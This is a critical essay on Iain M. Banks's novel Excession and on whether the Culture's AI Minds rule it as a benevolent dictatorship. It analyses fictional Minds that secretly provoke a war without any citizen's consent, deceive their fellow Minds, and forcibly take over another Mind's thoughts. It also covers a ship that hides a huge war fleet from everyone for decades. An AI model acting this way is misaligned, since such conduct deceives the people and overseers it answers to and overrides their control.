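# The secret war plot in Iain M. Banks's Excession and the case for calling the Culture a benevolent dictatorship

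## How is the Culture meant to be governed?

*Excession* (1996) is a science fiction novel in the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks's series about the Culture, a spacefaring society of humans and intelligent machines that has no money, written laws or formal government. In the novel, a few Minds, the Culture's most powerful machines, secretly lure a cruel alien society, the Affront, into a war so that the Culture can defeat and reform it. They hold no office that entitles them to do this, and they do not ask their fellow citizens. Whether this makes them the Culture's rulers depends partly on how the Culture ordinarily makes decisions, which Banks had described two years before the novel appeared.

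### Banks and the series

Banks (1954–2013) published general fiction as Iain Banks and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. According to Norman's doctoral thesis on the Culture series, *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, his publisher asked him to use separate names. The series has ten books, from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), each with its own story and mostly new characters. *Excession*, the fifth, won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel.

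*Excession* focuses more on the ship Minds than the earlier books do. Those mostly follow people at the Culture's edges: a mercenary who fights against it, a games player on a mission to a foreign empire, and a soldier it hires. SF Encyclopedia's entry *Banks, Iain M* describes the Minds of *Excession* as "the true Culture", with the humans having their love affairs in the foreground. Long stretches of the book consist of messages between ships, so the reader sees directly how Minds make decisions among themselves.

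Covert interference was part of Banks's idea of the Culture from the start. In a 2010 email interview with Roberts (2014), Banks recalled that he invented the Culture while preparing to write *Use of Weapons*. He wanted the novel's hero, Zakalwe, a supremely able warrior, to be working for the good side, so he needed "a society basically on the side of the angels" that would still use such a man for its "dirty but justified work".

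### Citizens, Minds and secret agents

The fullest account of Culture politics is an essay by Banks. Ken MacLeod, a friend since their schooldays and later a science fiction writer, posted it at Banks's request on 10 August 1994 to a discussion group on Usenet, a network of public message boards that predates the web. Banks was answering readers' questions about the books already in print, and he opened with a reminder that the Culture "doesn't really exist". The essay is good evidence of what he had in mind, but it appeared before *Excession* was published, so he was not defending the Culture against anything in that novel, and the essay cannot settle what happens in it.

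In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), Banks wrote that the Culture began about nine thousand years before the stories, when ships and space habitats from seven or eight humanoid species formed a loose federation to stay independent of the states and companies they had come from. He thought life in space favours anarchy in any case. The Culture now has some thirty trillion people, who normally live for three and a half to four centuries. Machines too simple to be conscious do the manufacturing, and human work has become a kind of play. Hardly anyone lives on a planet. Most people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star and may eventually hold fifty billion people each. Others live on ships or inside hollowed-out asteroids.

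The machine citizens are mainly drones and Minds. Drones are independent machines of roughly human intelligence. Minds are vastly more intelligent, and they run the ships and many of the habitats. An Orbital has a Hub at its centre, where the controlling intelligence, often a Mind, manages transport, manufacturing, maintenance and communications for everyone on the ring. A ship's Mind is even more closely tied to its vessel. Banks compares it to the brain in a human body, with the rest of the ship as life support and transport. The largest ships in ordinary service, the General Systems Vehicles, are kilometres long and carry millions of inhabitants. Banks estimates that one has at least the abilities of a large state, and arguably those of a whole planet.

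Other machines have designed the Minds for nearly all of the Culture's history. Broadly, a new Mind should want to live, to experience things and to understand them, and should find its own thinking rewarding. Minds otherwise vary a great deal in character. The Culture tolerates those that have left the mainstream or merely behave oddly, and usually calls them Eccentric.

Contact handles the Culture's dealings with other civilisations. It finds them, studies them and, if it thinks it wise, intervenes in their affairs. Special Circumstances, Contact's secret service, handles espionage and covert intervention. Both are tiny compared with the Culture as a whole, so most citizens take no part in foreign policy. Banks calls Contact "almost a civilisation within a civilisation" and says that it is no more typical of the Culture than an army is of a peaceful country.

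### Who votes, and on what

Politics in the Culture consists of referenda. In general, any citizen may propose a ballot on any issue at any time, and each citizen has one vote. If the issue concerns only a habitat or part of one, the vote is open to all those, "human and machine", who can reasonably claim that the outcome will affect them. Banks's account includes no parliament, parties or terms of office. People who want to sway the result argue their case on the public information network, where Banks thinks an individual has the most influence.

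After the vote, the Hub or another supervisory machine usually carries out the decision and monitors how things go. Humans also take part, generally by rota, but as liaison officers with little power to decide anything. Banks writes that one of the few rules the Culture follows with any exactness is that people's access to power should be in inverse proportion to their desire for it. He adds that anyone with political ambitions would find the levers of power "extremely widely distributed, and very short".

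Formally, this is about as equal as a voting system can be. A Mind that runs a world of billions has one vote, and so does each of its residents. But Banks gives no minimum turnout or majority threshold, and he does not say who decides whether a claim to be affected is reasonable. Nor does he explain what the voters could do if the machine responsible for carrying out their decision refused or did it badly. This last omission is important because the voters depend on the machines to act on their decisions, though a few pages of background for fans can't be expected to serve as a constitution.

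The Culture used this system to decide on its long war against the Idirans, an expanding religious empire, about five centuries before the events of *Excession*. By Banks's account, each ship and each habitat held its own vote on whether there should be a war just before it began. The losing minority did not have to fight. It declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Much of it never came back, and at the time of the stories it still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals. The Culture therefore has a precedent for deciding on war by vote, with a way out for those who disagree, which is a useful standard for judging a war that a few Minds arrange in secret.

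### Voting aboard a ship

Banks makes one exception to his own rules, for starships. He writes that a ship's "intellectual-structural cohesion" limits the sort of votes that can work on board. This makes sense if the Mind is to the ship as a brain is to a body, because passengers who vote on where the ship should go are then voting on what the Mind does with its own body. When Roberts asked him about the comparison in 2010, Banks explained that a ship was "not there to be commanded in the Star Trek manner".

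Banks softens the exception slightly. He says that, as a rule, even the most arrogant craft "at least pretend to listen" when people on board suggest something, such as a detour to watch a supernova or a larger area of parkland. This is a joke in a lighthearted essay, but the wording is revealing. He calls these people "guests", though elsewhere he ranks them somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites. Pretending to listen is a courtesy that gives them no say, and Banks mentions no rule requiring it.

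The exception for ships covers only a small share of the population. Most citizens live on Orbitals, where the ordinary voting rules apply, and even in busy periods no more than a tenth of the population is travelling in space. But Contact works largely from ships, and Banks credits its General Systems Vehicles with the abilities of a state. Voting is therefore weakest where the Culture meets other civilisations and where it keeps much of its force. An Orbital's residents can vote on what happens to their Orbital, but Banks describes no comparable vote by which a ship's passengers could stop it from taking part in an intervention.

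### Manners in place of law

The Culture has no laws. It has what Banks calls manners, or agreed forms of behaviour, and the normal penalties for breaking them are social. People stop speaking to the offender, stop inviting them to parties, or publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. Theft hardly arises, because anyone can have almost anything and objects have only sentimental value.

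The Culture backs its manners with some force when people are violent. It offers a murderer treatment and assigns a slap-drone, a machine that follows the murderer for life to prevent another murder. Murder includes causing the total loss of an AI's personality. Banks writes that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory", which is hard to reconcile with a guard that the murderer cannot send away. Perhaps he meant that the Culture never forces people to do anything and only prevents them from doing a few things.

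People who crave power mostly end up playing elaborate games, many of them in virtual reality. Someone who would rather try to rule a backward planet can get a ship without a Mind, but Contact may follow and do whatever it thinks appropriate to protect the locals. Those who renounce the Culture altogether lose access to its technology, and Contact supervises their arrival in their chosen society so that they do not start with too great an advantage.

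A few AIs turn out to have similar personality problems. They can choose a redesign in which they cooperate, a more limited role, or a similarly constrained exile. Banks does not say who would offer a Mind these choices, or who would enforce them if it refused all three. A slap-drone can restrain a human but would be of little use against a warship, and the only citizens strong enough to restrain a Mind are other Minds.

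### The taboo on reading minds

In the novels, though not in the essay, reading someone's thoughts without their consent is taboo, a rule of manners that binds the Minds in particular. A Mind can see inside solid objects and could in principle read a person's thoughts by examining the processes in the cells of the living brain. The Culture can also record a whole personality through the neural lace, an implant that grows with the brain, and revive the person after death. According to *Look to Windward* (2000), if the Culture had written laws, the first would protect the privacy of one's own thoughts. The novel's plot depends on the taboo, because an enemy agent comes to an Orbital on a mission against it and the Hub Mind does not read his thoughts.

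In *Excession*, the ship Grey Area is the one Mind known to break the rule against reading people's minds without their consent. Gillis (2008), in *A Few Notes On The Culture & Anarchism*, an anarchist's critique of the series, describes it doing so to track down, torture and kill fascists, and occasionally to help someone over a trauma. The other Minds despise and shun it, but it remains at large and goes on reading minds. No court or slap-drone enforces manners on a Mind, only the bad opinion of its peers, which seems to be enough for nearly all Minds but is plainly not enough for the Grey Area.

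Gillis, unusually, sides with the offending ship, the Grey Area, which he calls the only character he found "sufficiently anarchistic". He thinks the hostility to mind-reading shows how comfortable the Culture is with secrecy and subtle manipulation. This seems unfair to the taboo, which protects humans who could not stop a Mind from reading their thoughts. But he is right about the secrecy, because the taboo does not oblige Minds to disclose their own plans to people.

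### Two names for the arrangement

Critics often describe the Minds as governing the Culture. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, says they "govern the worlds" on which citizens live, and Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Excession* describes the Culture as a society "subtly controlled" by them. Others accept Banks's account of a society without laws or offices.

The first is anarchy, in which the Culture is, as Gillis puts it, "devoid of laws and government" and only free association holds its members together. The second is benevolent dictatorship, or rule by a power that acts for its subjects' good but that they cannot check or remove. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, come close to this view when they find in the novels "a post-political order" where superintelligent systems govern on everyone else's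 behalf.

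## How does the secret plot work?

The plotters wanted a war with the Affront, and they needed the Affront to start it. They helped a group of Affronters steal a fleet of Culture warships from a remote store when the Affront had a strong reason to want such a fleet. The thieves thought they had found a disloyal Culture ship and a chance to make their species a great power. Everyone else would think the Affront had attacked without provocation, and the Culture could then fight a war it was almost certain to win.

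Most accounts of the novel support this outline, but they differ on who started the scheme and how many Minds took part, partly because of the way Banks tells the story.

### A plot told through messages

Much of the plot is told through messages between ships. Each message has a heading that lists its signal type, encryption level, time, sender and recipient. Allbery, in a review of the book, compares the exchanges to email. Some messages go to a whole group, as on a mailing list, and others are private. The ships form alliances, talk through back channels and forward one another's messages to third parties. Readers can therefore often tell that two ships are hiding something from the others before learning what it is.

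The messages are good evidence of what a ship said, to whom and when, but weaker evidence of what it wanted. When a plotter writes to the whole group, its readers include Minds it means to deceive, and a Mind that shares its suspicions with a friend may be wrong. The main exception is the Attitude Adjuster, the warship that helps the Affront carry out the theft. Banks reports some of its thoughts directly, so its motives are clearer than those of its fellow plotters. The reader mostly has to infer theirs from what they do and from what other Minds come to believe about them.

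Readers disagree about whether this is fair. J-Sun, in *Excession [Spoilers]*, a discussion on a science fiction forum, complains that the book offers so few clues to the conspiracy that readers can only wait for the answer. In J-Sun's copy, one warship discovers the war on pages 239 to 246, sets off to attack on pages 287 to 291 and attacks on pages 324 to 328. The long stretches about other things in between may explain the complaint. A reviewer on Worlds Without End found the number of odd ship names confusing. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Excession*, however, praises the twists that kept overturning the reviewer's theories about who was on whose side.

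The plot is easier to follow in the order events happen, which is not quite the order in which Banks reveals them.

### The disagreement over the Affront

The Affront are an expanding species that is systematically cruel to the peoples it has conquered and to its own females and junior males. Other species gave them the name as a criticism, but they took it as a compliment and adopted it. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, one of their first uses of genetic engineering was to alter their females so that sex caused them only pain and fear. But they are also boisterous, funny and surprisingly good company, and they wanted friendly relations with the Culture.

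The Culture had long regarded the Affront as a problem but had not decided that it had to go to war over them. SelfAwarePatterns (2026), a blog that reviewed the novel, describes the Culture as containing the Affront and trying to develop them, while the Affront chafed at the restrictions. The plotters thought this policy inadequate. They believed that there was a moral duty to curb the Affront's cruelty by any means, and that victims would keep suffering while the Culture waited for its policy to work.

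One objection to using force was that, as TV Tropes points out, the Affront were not at war with the Culture, so even a humanitarian intervention would have made the Culture look like an open aggressor. The Culture had voted to fight the Idirans centuries earlier, but they were a different sort of enemy. Attacking the Affront would have meant starting a war with a neighbour that was asking for better relations. The plotters could avoid this problem if the Affront attacked first.

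The Attitude Adjuster had its own reasons for giving up on persuasion. It thought the Affront knew exactly what they were doing when they hurt others, and revelled in it. Many in the Culture saw them as jolly fellows with some bad habits who were cruel only through thoughtlessness, but the ship thought their good humour was partly an accident and partly a ploy. In the passage that follows the ship's thoughts, Banks writes that "Their cruelty was the point". If so, friendly contact was unlikely to make the Affront less cruel, because they would have to give up what they valued most.

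This is the view of a ship that is betraying the Affront, so it is better evidence of the ship's motive than of what the Affront are like. Still, the Affront's conduct gives that view plenty of support, since they have deliberately reengineered half of their own species to suffer.

According to TV Tropes, the Affront do not seem to have been planning a betrayal on their own. They were willing to steal a fleet when someone showed them how, and they might have tried something similar one day. But the plotters did more than speed up a war that was already coming.

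### The Excession and the group that met it

The Excession appears without warning at the edge of Culture space. It is a perfect black sphere that seems to be older than the universe, and nobody can probe it. It also connects to hyperspace on both sides of ordinary space at once, which the Minds had thought impossible. Whoever made it must be far ahead of the Culture, which is used to being more advanced than the societies it meets. Banks calls this an Outside Context Problem, something a civilisation cannot prepare for and usually encounters only once, because the encounter destroys it. His example is a prosperous island tribe that sees its first steamship enter the bay, carrying soldiers who claim the island for an emperor.

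Minds handle an emergency like this by forming a group, since the Culture has no government to take charge. *Mind Incident Group*, an article in the fan-written Culture Wiki, describes the usual process. A Mind in Contact or, more often, Special Circumstances notices a possible incident and starts an informal, typically secretive discussion with one or more like-minded Minds. They bring in others as the incident grows. Eventually a coordinator is elected, appointed or assigned, and the group may then act more openly and call on ships and other resources from outside.

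The Interesting Times Gang handled the Excession. Its first coordinator, the Wisdom Like Silence, had been assigned at random, and the others threw it out for being boring. They invited in several legendary Minds, some of which people had believed lost, including the Shoot Them Later, the Limivorous, the Full Refund, the Different Tan and the Not Invented Here, which became the new coordinator. Members got their places through their reputations, their usefulness or the opinion of other members, and citizens had no part in choosing them.

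The group was a convenient place to run a plot from, because a plotter inside it could learn what the Culture knew about the crisis and help decide what the Culture did next. It was also normal for a Mind to send encrypted messages to a few trusted colleagues during an emergency, so the plotters' secrecy would not in itself look suspicious.

Minds in the novel are used to keeping secrets from one another. Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series*, quotes a passage in which human plots amount to practical jokes, jealousies and unhappy love affairs, while Minds may conceal the discovery of whole civilisations or "try to alter the course of a developed culture". The last phrase fairly describes what the plotters were doing to the Affront. The novel also mentions a report on "allowed subterfuges", which TV Tropes takes to be the result of the earlier intervention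 against the empire of Azad in *The Player of Games*. The Culture therefore seems to have had some rules about when its agents could deceive people, although this passing reference doesn't show what they permitted.

### How old was the plan?

No one, including the plotters, foresaw the Excession. They may have devised the whole scheme after it appeared, or they may already have had a plan to provoke the Affront and seen that the object would help. Kara.Reviews says a faction used the distraction to engineer a "compassionate war", which fits either possibility.

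The plan seems more likely to predate the Excession's appearance. The plotters needed Affronters who were prepared to attack the Culture, a store of warships they could get into and a Culture warship willing to help rob it. Minds could work out such a scheme in moments, but they would still have had to win the trust of Affronters, who think more slowly. It would be quite a coincidence if all of this first came together during an unrelated emergency. If the plan is older, the Excession determined when the plotters acted and gave the Affront something to fight over.

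### The theft at Pittance

Pittance is an asteroid in which the Culture keeps mothballed warships. The Culture Wiki describes it as a fragment of the core of a planet that a collision broke up more than four billion years ago. It had drifted between the stars ever since, until the Culture adjusted its course, which would have taken it through a star system in another five and a half thousand years. The ships stand in halls, in lines and rows of sixty-four. A Mind near the centre, designed for a remote and passive existence, looks after the place. Its only companions are a drone it controls and one human who prefers to be alone.

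Pittance's isolation made it a sensible place to keep weapons that nobody expected to need soon. It was also a good place to rob, because there were hardly any witnesses and the loss could go unnoticed until someone called or came to check.

The Affront could not easily have managed the robbery alone, because their technology was well behind the Culture's. They had help from the Attitude Adjuster, a Culture warship of the Limited Offensive Unit class that was secretly working for the plotters. By the time another Culture warship, the Killing Time, sent a small craft to look at the store, the Attitude Adjuster and the Affront controlled the store's defences. They used them to destroy the craft as it approached, according to The Culture Wiki's *Killing Time*. The attack revealed the theft, but the thieves had already taken what they came for.

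Controlling the asteroid was not enough to control the warships stored there, because the ships had their own Minds. These Minds were Culture citizens with no known grudge against the Culture, so an Affront officer could hardly order them to attack their own side. The Attitude Adjuster therefore woke the ships and, according to the Culture Wiki, "tricked" their Minds, which went on doing as it asked. When the Killing Time later came looking for the Attitude Adjuster among the stolen fleet, the Attitude Adjuster got the other ships to imitate it, which worked briefly.

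It is less clear what story the Attitude Adjuster told the other warships, but they were easy to mislead. They had been dormant and were waking into a crisis, and the ship that brought them the news was a Culture warship like themselves, so they had no particular reason to suspect it. Most of the ships that went to war for the Affront were therefore victims of the plot, although they would have looked like traitors from outside.

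### What the Affront thought was happening

The plot depended on the Affront mistakenly believing that the Attitude Adjuster had turned against the Culture. If they had guessed that other Minds were behind it, they would have realised that someone in the Culture wanted them to take the ships, and the offer would have looked much less attractive.

This may explain an odd disagreement among summaries of the novel. SciFi Mind's *Excession by Iain M. Banks* says that the Affront started the conspiracy with the help of a disgruntled Mind. Most other accounts say that Minds led the Affront into it, and the novel's mystery about the conspiracy would make little sense otherwise. But SciFi Mind's version is probably close to what the Affronters believed. Although the ship was manipulating them, they would have thought that the scheme was theirs and that they were using an unhappy ship.

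TV Tropes says that the plotters manipulated a splinter group within the Affront, so they did not have to persuade the whole species. J-Sun mentions an individual Affront conspirator among the few characters who die. Dealing with a small group made it easier to keep the secret, but a theft by a few extremists would not obviously justify a war against the rest of the Affront. Affront leaders who knew nothing about the raid could have disowned it and offered to return the ships.

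The plot could work only if the rest of the Affront wanted to keep the fleet the raiders had taken. The fleet was far better than anything the Affront could build, and the Excession gave them an immediate use for it.

### The bait

The stolen fleet set out for the Excession so that the Affront could claim it. No one knew what the object could do, but its makers could evidently do things that the Culture could not. If the Affront held it and learned to use it, they might never have to accept the Culture's restrictions again. The plot depended on the Affront believing that they could reach it before the Culture gathered enough ships to stop them, and hold it afterwards.

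The attempt to seize the Excession also made the crime much harder for the Culture to overlook. If the Affront had taken the ships home and hidden them, the Culture might have treated this as a theft and tried to negotiate. It could hardly do that while the stolen warships were on their way to seize the most important object anyone had ever found. The Affront also had reason to think this was their best chance, because the Culture was preoccupied with the Excession.

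The plotters expected the Affront to lose. Kirkus Reviews describes a war that the Affront "only gradually realize they've been suckered into" and cannot possibly win. Even with the stolen ships, the Affront had only a small part of the Culture's strength, and those ships would fight for them only as long as the Attitude Adjuster kept up its deception. The plotters seem to have been confident they could start the war without losing control of it.

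That was a bold assumption to make near an object that no one understood. The plotters had also misjudged the forces on their own side. The Interesting Times Gang had asked the Sleeper Service, an Eccentric ship, to go to the Excession, and it turned out to have secretly built a huge war fleet.

### What the war was for

The plotters wanted to change the way the Affront lived. Worlds Without End says the war was meant to let the Culture impose more enlightened rules on them. The Culture had been reluctant to attack a neighbour at peace, but the theft would give it a reason to fight. Victory would then give it the power to impose those rules and stop the cruelty directly.

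The plotters' plans for after the victory are less clear. They may have wanted to occupy the Affront's worlds, free the subject species and leave, or to supervise the Affront for generations. Summaries of the novel cover how the war was to begin in much more detail than how it was to end. Perhaps the plotters thought the Culture would know what to do once it had won, since Contact had long experience of changing other societies. But a short war that only forced the Affront to return the ships would not have achieved what they wanted.

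Another Mind, the Anticipation of a New Lover's Arrival, judges the Minds' behaviour in the crisis much more harshly. It complains that they all rushed to possess the Excession and hide it from others, and that they were planning a pre-emptive war. It says they had become "just like the kings of old, fighting over gold and rubies". The plotters may therefore have wanted the Excession too, and their concern for the Affront's victims may have been partly an excuse.

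The complaint seems fair about the Minds as a whole. It fits the plotters less well, because their scheme sent a hostile fleet straight towards the Excession, which was a poor way to secure it for the Culture. According to Kara.Reviews, the Culture missed a huge opportunity with the Excession because one section of the Culture could not resist playing political games. The plotters probably cared mainly about the Affront and were willing to risk the Excession to deal with them.

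### Who had to be deceived

The plotters had to deceive their own side as thoroughly as they deceived the Affront. If other Minds had known who was behind the theft, they could have stopped it, or at least refused to treat it as a reason for war. The honest members of the Interesting Times Gang therefore had to believe that the Affront had caused a second emergency. So did the Culture's citizens, who would be asked to support a war, and the other civilisations whose opinion had made an open attack unattractive.

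TV Tropes calls the plot a false flag operation, which usually means that one side carries out an attack and makes it look like the work of another. The plot doesn't quite fit that definition, because the Affront really do take the ships and mean to use them. The plotters conceal their own part in arranging the attack. They are more like a police agent who suggests a robbery to a gang and supplies the getaway car so that his colleagues can make arrests. The gang is guilty of the robbery, but it might never have happened without him.

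J-Sun compares the plot to the way the United States is suspected of encouraging Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990, by letting him think that it would not object. The comparison captures that the victim of the trick is also an aggressor, but the plotters did much more than give a misleading signal. Their agent helped the Affront break into the store and persuaded the warships to follow them.

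### Who was in on it?

Accounts of the novel differ most about who was in the plot. Fetlińska writes that "the ITG", meaning the Interesting Times Gang, manipulated the Affront and intended to use the attack as an excuse for war. Taken literally, this would make the group responsible for half of the crisis it was managing. Kara.Reviews blames a faction within the group, and TV Tropes refers to rogue Minds.

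The narrower accounts are more convincing. According to Kirkus Reviews, some Minds in the story suspect others of a conspiracy. If the whole group had been involved, the plotters would not have needed to hide anything from its other members, and much of the private messaging would have been pointless. Fetlińska's essay is about how Minds think and feel, and she explicitly leaves the politics aside, so she may have used the group's name as shorthand for the members who took part.

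Whether the Culture's main emergency committee agreed on the war affects how one judges the Culture. If the committee had agreed, the plot would look something like a secret government decision. If a few members were deceiving the rest, it would look more like a conspiracy within a government.

The Attitude Adjuster's guilt is the easiest to establish, because Banks shows it carrying out the theft. It was probably not the most senior plotter, since someone had to make use of the war once it began and manage the Culture's response, which a single warship could not do. The Not Invented Here is an obvious suspect because, as coordinator of the Interesting Times Gang, it was better placed than anyone to do this. But holding that post does not prove guilt by itself. The Different Tan and the Shoot Them Later had joined through the same round of invitations, and an invitation is not evidence of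 guilt either.

The Attitude Adjuster knew more than it had told the ships it woke. The Killing Time eventually caught up with it and demanded, among other things, the names of the other conspirators.

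## Who exposes the plot, and what happens to the plotters?

Several other Minds already suspected a plot when the Killing Time made this demand, though Kirkus Reviews suggests they did not know its purpose. A review on Dragonmount, a fantasy fan site, describes one group of Minds trying to expose another, and connects the conspiracy with an earlier appearance of the Excession. That connection is odd, since the plotters' target was the Affront, but it may be close to what the suspicious Minds feared at first. Anyone who behaved strangely about such an important object might have been hiding what they knew about it.

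### The Minds that grew suspicious

The Serious Callers Only and the Shoot Them Later were among the suspicious Minds and compared notes in private. In Fandom's list of Culture ships, the Serious Callers Only is a Limited Systems Vehicle, a smaller version of a General Systems Vehicle. The Shoot Them Later is an Eccentric from the AhForgetIt Tendency, an offshoot at the edge of the Culture. As a member of the Interesting Times Gang, it could compare what the plotters told the group with what was happening, but the plotters could also see whatever it told the group.

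This made it hard to report a suspicion. The Interesting Times Gang was the nearest thing to an authority in the crisis, and a Mind that reported one to the Gang would have warned the suspects.

Fandom's list points out that the novel contradicts itself about the past of the Not Invented Here, the group's coordinator. Characters indicate at one point that most people, even in Special Circumstances, believe the ship was lost five centuries earlier. Elsewhere Banks writes that it had always been an apparently normal part of the Culture, with a very well-documented history. Banks may have made a mistake, but if both accounts were circulating, a cautious Mind would have had good reason not to confide in the ship.

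The theft at Pittance gave the suspicious Minds firmer evidence, since the Affront could hardly have managed it without help. Once the Attitude Adjuster turned up with the stolen fleet, its part in the theft was clear enough, but it could have been acting alone or for almost anyone.

According to Fandom's list, the Attitude Adjuster had officially given up its main weapons but was in fact fully armed, and its parent ship was a Contact vessel called the Steely Glint. Someone had presumably let it keep those weapons, so its parent was a sensible place to start asking. But being the parent of a guilty ship doesn't prove involvement, and according to the same list, another warship in the novel, the Frank Exchange of Views, was also fully armed despite its official disarmament.

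The Killing Time was a safer ally than most, because the thieves had tried to destroy it at Pittance. TV Tropes notes that before it went after them, it asked various ships to take a copy of its mind, so that a new ship could carry on its memories and personality if it died. The Shoot Them Later accepted the copy.

### The Killing Time attacks

The Killing Time expected to die. It left mines and missiles in the path of the stolen fleet, then flew to meet it at a speed that was wrecking its engines. Pittance had held 384 warships. The first wave contained 96, and the second was the same size but more spread out, so the Killing Time assumed there would be four equal waves. It guessed that the commander would be near the middle of the third.

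It was right about the commander but wrong about the waves, because the fourth had only fourteen ships. If it had known this, it would have attacked the second wave and presumably missed the Attitude Adjuster, so it caught the plotters' agent partly by luck.

As the Killing Time tore through the fleet, it checked one ship after another with its effector, a device that can reach into another machine and control it. The Attitude Adjuster was puzzled that a warship of that class wasn't doing far more damage, then realised that the attacker was looking for it. It told the five nearest ships to disguise themselves as the Attitude Adjuster, and the Killing Time destroyed the first one it examined. But the Attitude Adjuster thought the ship had been destroyed too quickly for the attacker to have been completely fooled. It ordered the rest of the fleet to copy it too, but the next ship had not finished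 changing when the Killing Time examined it and moved on. The Attitude Adjuster had just realised that it had made itself a target when the Killing Time found it.

The Attitude Adjuster thought the Killing Time was attacking out of a grudge at having been tricked, and doubted that its peers had approved the mission. "This wasn't war, this was peevishness", it thought. It had an interest in thinking badly of a ship that had come to kill it, but the Killing Time's delight in its own righteousness makes the charge believable. Fetlińska argues that Banks's machine minds share a highly developed emotional life with humans, which would include wounded pride. The Killing Time also had a better reason to look for this particular ship, because the Attitude Adjuster could identify the others.

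The Killing Time destroyed at least four of the other stolen warships, which had done nothing worse than believe a lie. It crippled a fifth and tried to talk to it, but that ship fired on it. When the Killing Time tried to take control, the crippled ship's automatic systems blew the ship up. In his 1994 essay, Banks counts the total loss of an AI's personality as murder. War may have been an exception, and copies of some of these Minds may have existed elsewhere, but the Killing Time did not check before attacking.

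The deceived ships went on believing the lie after the Attitude Adjuster's death, at least for a while. They carried on towards the Excession, and none turned back to fight. The Killing Time was surprised to find itself unharmed apart from the damage it had done to its own engines. The whole engagement had taken eleven microseconds.

### How the Attitude Adjuster died

According to TV Tropes, the Killing Time took control of the Attitude Adjuster's mind and made it conclude that it had done something unforgivable. The Attitude Adjuster then killed itself by tearing itself apart, while the Killing Time watched to make sure.

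This is a disturbing way to get justice. The Killing Time was controlling the Attitude Adjuster's thoughts, so the Attitude Adjuster's remorse is no better as evidence than a confession extracted by torture. If the remorse had been its own, its death would at least have been an admission of guilt. Any names it gave up are just as unreliable, because a ship that can make another Mind want to die can probably make it accuse whomever the attacker already suspects. The other Minds would have needed other evidence to support the accusation.

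It is unclear whether the Culture's taboo on entering minds applies to what the Killing Time did. TV Tropes describes this use of effectors as taboo, at least when the victim is a living creature, which leaves open what one Mind may do to another in battle. The Grey Area became an outcast for doing much the same to humans. One of its victims was a retired soldier who had taken part in a genocide. The Grey Area made him live through his victims' deaths until his hearts gave out.

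### The fleet inside the Sleeper Service

The Sleeper Service had a much larger secret than the plotters did. The ship was a General Systems Vehicle, once called the Quietly Confident, and originally had three Minds. When one became Eccentric, the other two left, so nobody of equal intelligence remained on board to see what it was doing.

For about forty years the Sleeper Service had appeared to be a harmless oddity that stored people in suspended animation and posed them in elaborate scenes from everyday life. The Culture watched it, and another General Systems Vehicle, the Yawning Angel, followed it. But the Sleeper Service had converted much of its spare mass into engine, and when the Interesting Times Gang asked it to go to the Excession, it left the Yawning Angel behind. The Sleeper Service reached about 233,500 times the speed of light. Fandom's list gives 104,000 as the normal top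 cruising speed for ships of its class and 146,000 as the Yawning Angel's top speed.

The Sleeper Service had also built more than 80,000 warships, over two hundred for every ship stored at Pittance. Most were of smaller classes, though according to TV Tropes even those could each kill a planet, and 512 belonged to the Abominator class, one of the most powerful the Culture ever built. According to Fandom, semi-slaved AIs controlled the ships on its list, rather than independent Minds. Unlike the plotters, the Sleeper Service had a fleet that would obey it, so it could use enough force to fight a major war without anyone else's agreement.

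### Who knew about the fleet?

Few people, if any, knew that the Sleeper Service was building warships. TV Tropes says nobody had even considered the possibility. It also says the ship was only, or mostly, pretending to be Eccentric and was really a Special Circumstances agent waiting for orders. Gizmodo's guide to the series calls it a former Special Circumstances ship, which would make the fleet more of a private project.

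These descriptions are closer than they seem. Someone in Special Circumstances could have known that the ship was still loyal without knowing what it was carrying. The Interesting Times Gang evidently thought the ship was good for more than storing sleepers, because it took the trouble to meet the ship's condition for going, which was that a human, Byr Genar-Hofoen, come aboard to see his former lover. But the plotters were in that group, and they probably wouldn't have started their war so confidently if they had known that 80,000 warships outside their control would be waiting at the end of it.

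Secrecy helped defeat the plot. Honest Minds noticed that something was wrong and investigated, but they worked through private messages, and the Sleeper Service had spent decades deceiving others about the force that eventually faced the stolen fleet. Its warships were useful partly because nobody had been able to plan around them. If the Sleeper Service had told everyone what it was building, citizens could have objected, but the plotters could also have chosen another time or method.

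The Sleeper Service secretly built 80,000 warships while another ship was following it, so the discovery of one plot is poor evidence that the Culture would usually discover conspiracies. It happened to use its fleet against the Affront's stolen ships, but nobody else could have made sure that it would.

### How the war ended

When the stolen fleet approached the Excession, the Sleeper Service released its warships. The Excession responded by sending a wave of destructive energy towards the Sleeper Service. In desperation, the ship transmitted a complete copy of its mind into the object. The wave stopped, the Excession vanished and the brief war ended.

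TV Tropes credits the threat of the fleet with preventing a full war between the Culture and the Affront. This is plausible, since a few hundred stolen ships had no chance against 80,000. But the Excession's disappearance must have helped, because it removed the prize the Affront had come for. Producing the fleet beside an object that nobody understood was also dangerous, and may have provoked the attack that nearly destroyed the Sleeper Service. If so, the Sleeper Service made the plotters' mistake of assuming that it could control a confrontation there.

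The ship, which had hidden its plans from the rest of the Culture for decades, saved itself by sending the Excession a complete copy of its Mind. Banks does not make it entirely clear why this worked. The Excession turns out to have been assessing the civilisations it met, so perhaps the copy gave it the information it wanted.

The Affront did badly in the war but survived it. One Affronter captain tried to kill himself in an especially painful way rather than live with the defeat, and a Culture warship, the Heavy Messing, killed him to end his suffering. The Culture did not go on to reform the Affront, who were allowed to carry on as they were, according to TV Tropes. The war ended before it could achieve what the plotters had wanted from it.

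### The Excession's verdict

The Excession narrates the epilogue. It is a conscious being that had been acting as a bridge for others who travel between universes. It also reports on whether the societies it meets are fit to learn about a further existence beyond the universe. It decides that the societies in the novel are not ready, and adopts the name the Culture had given it, much as the Affront had adopted theirs.

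The verdict covers everyone the Excession met, so it puts the Culture in the same class as the Affront. That is an insult to a society that sees itself as an example to others. But the difference may not have been obvious to the Excession, because two fleets of Culture-built warships had arrived near it, one stolen with the help of Culture Minds and the other hidden from nearly all of them. SciFi Mind calls the Excession's report the ultimate outsider's view of this universe.

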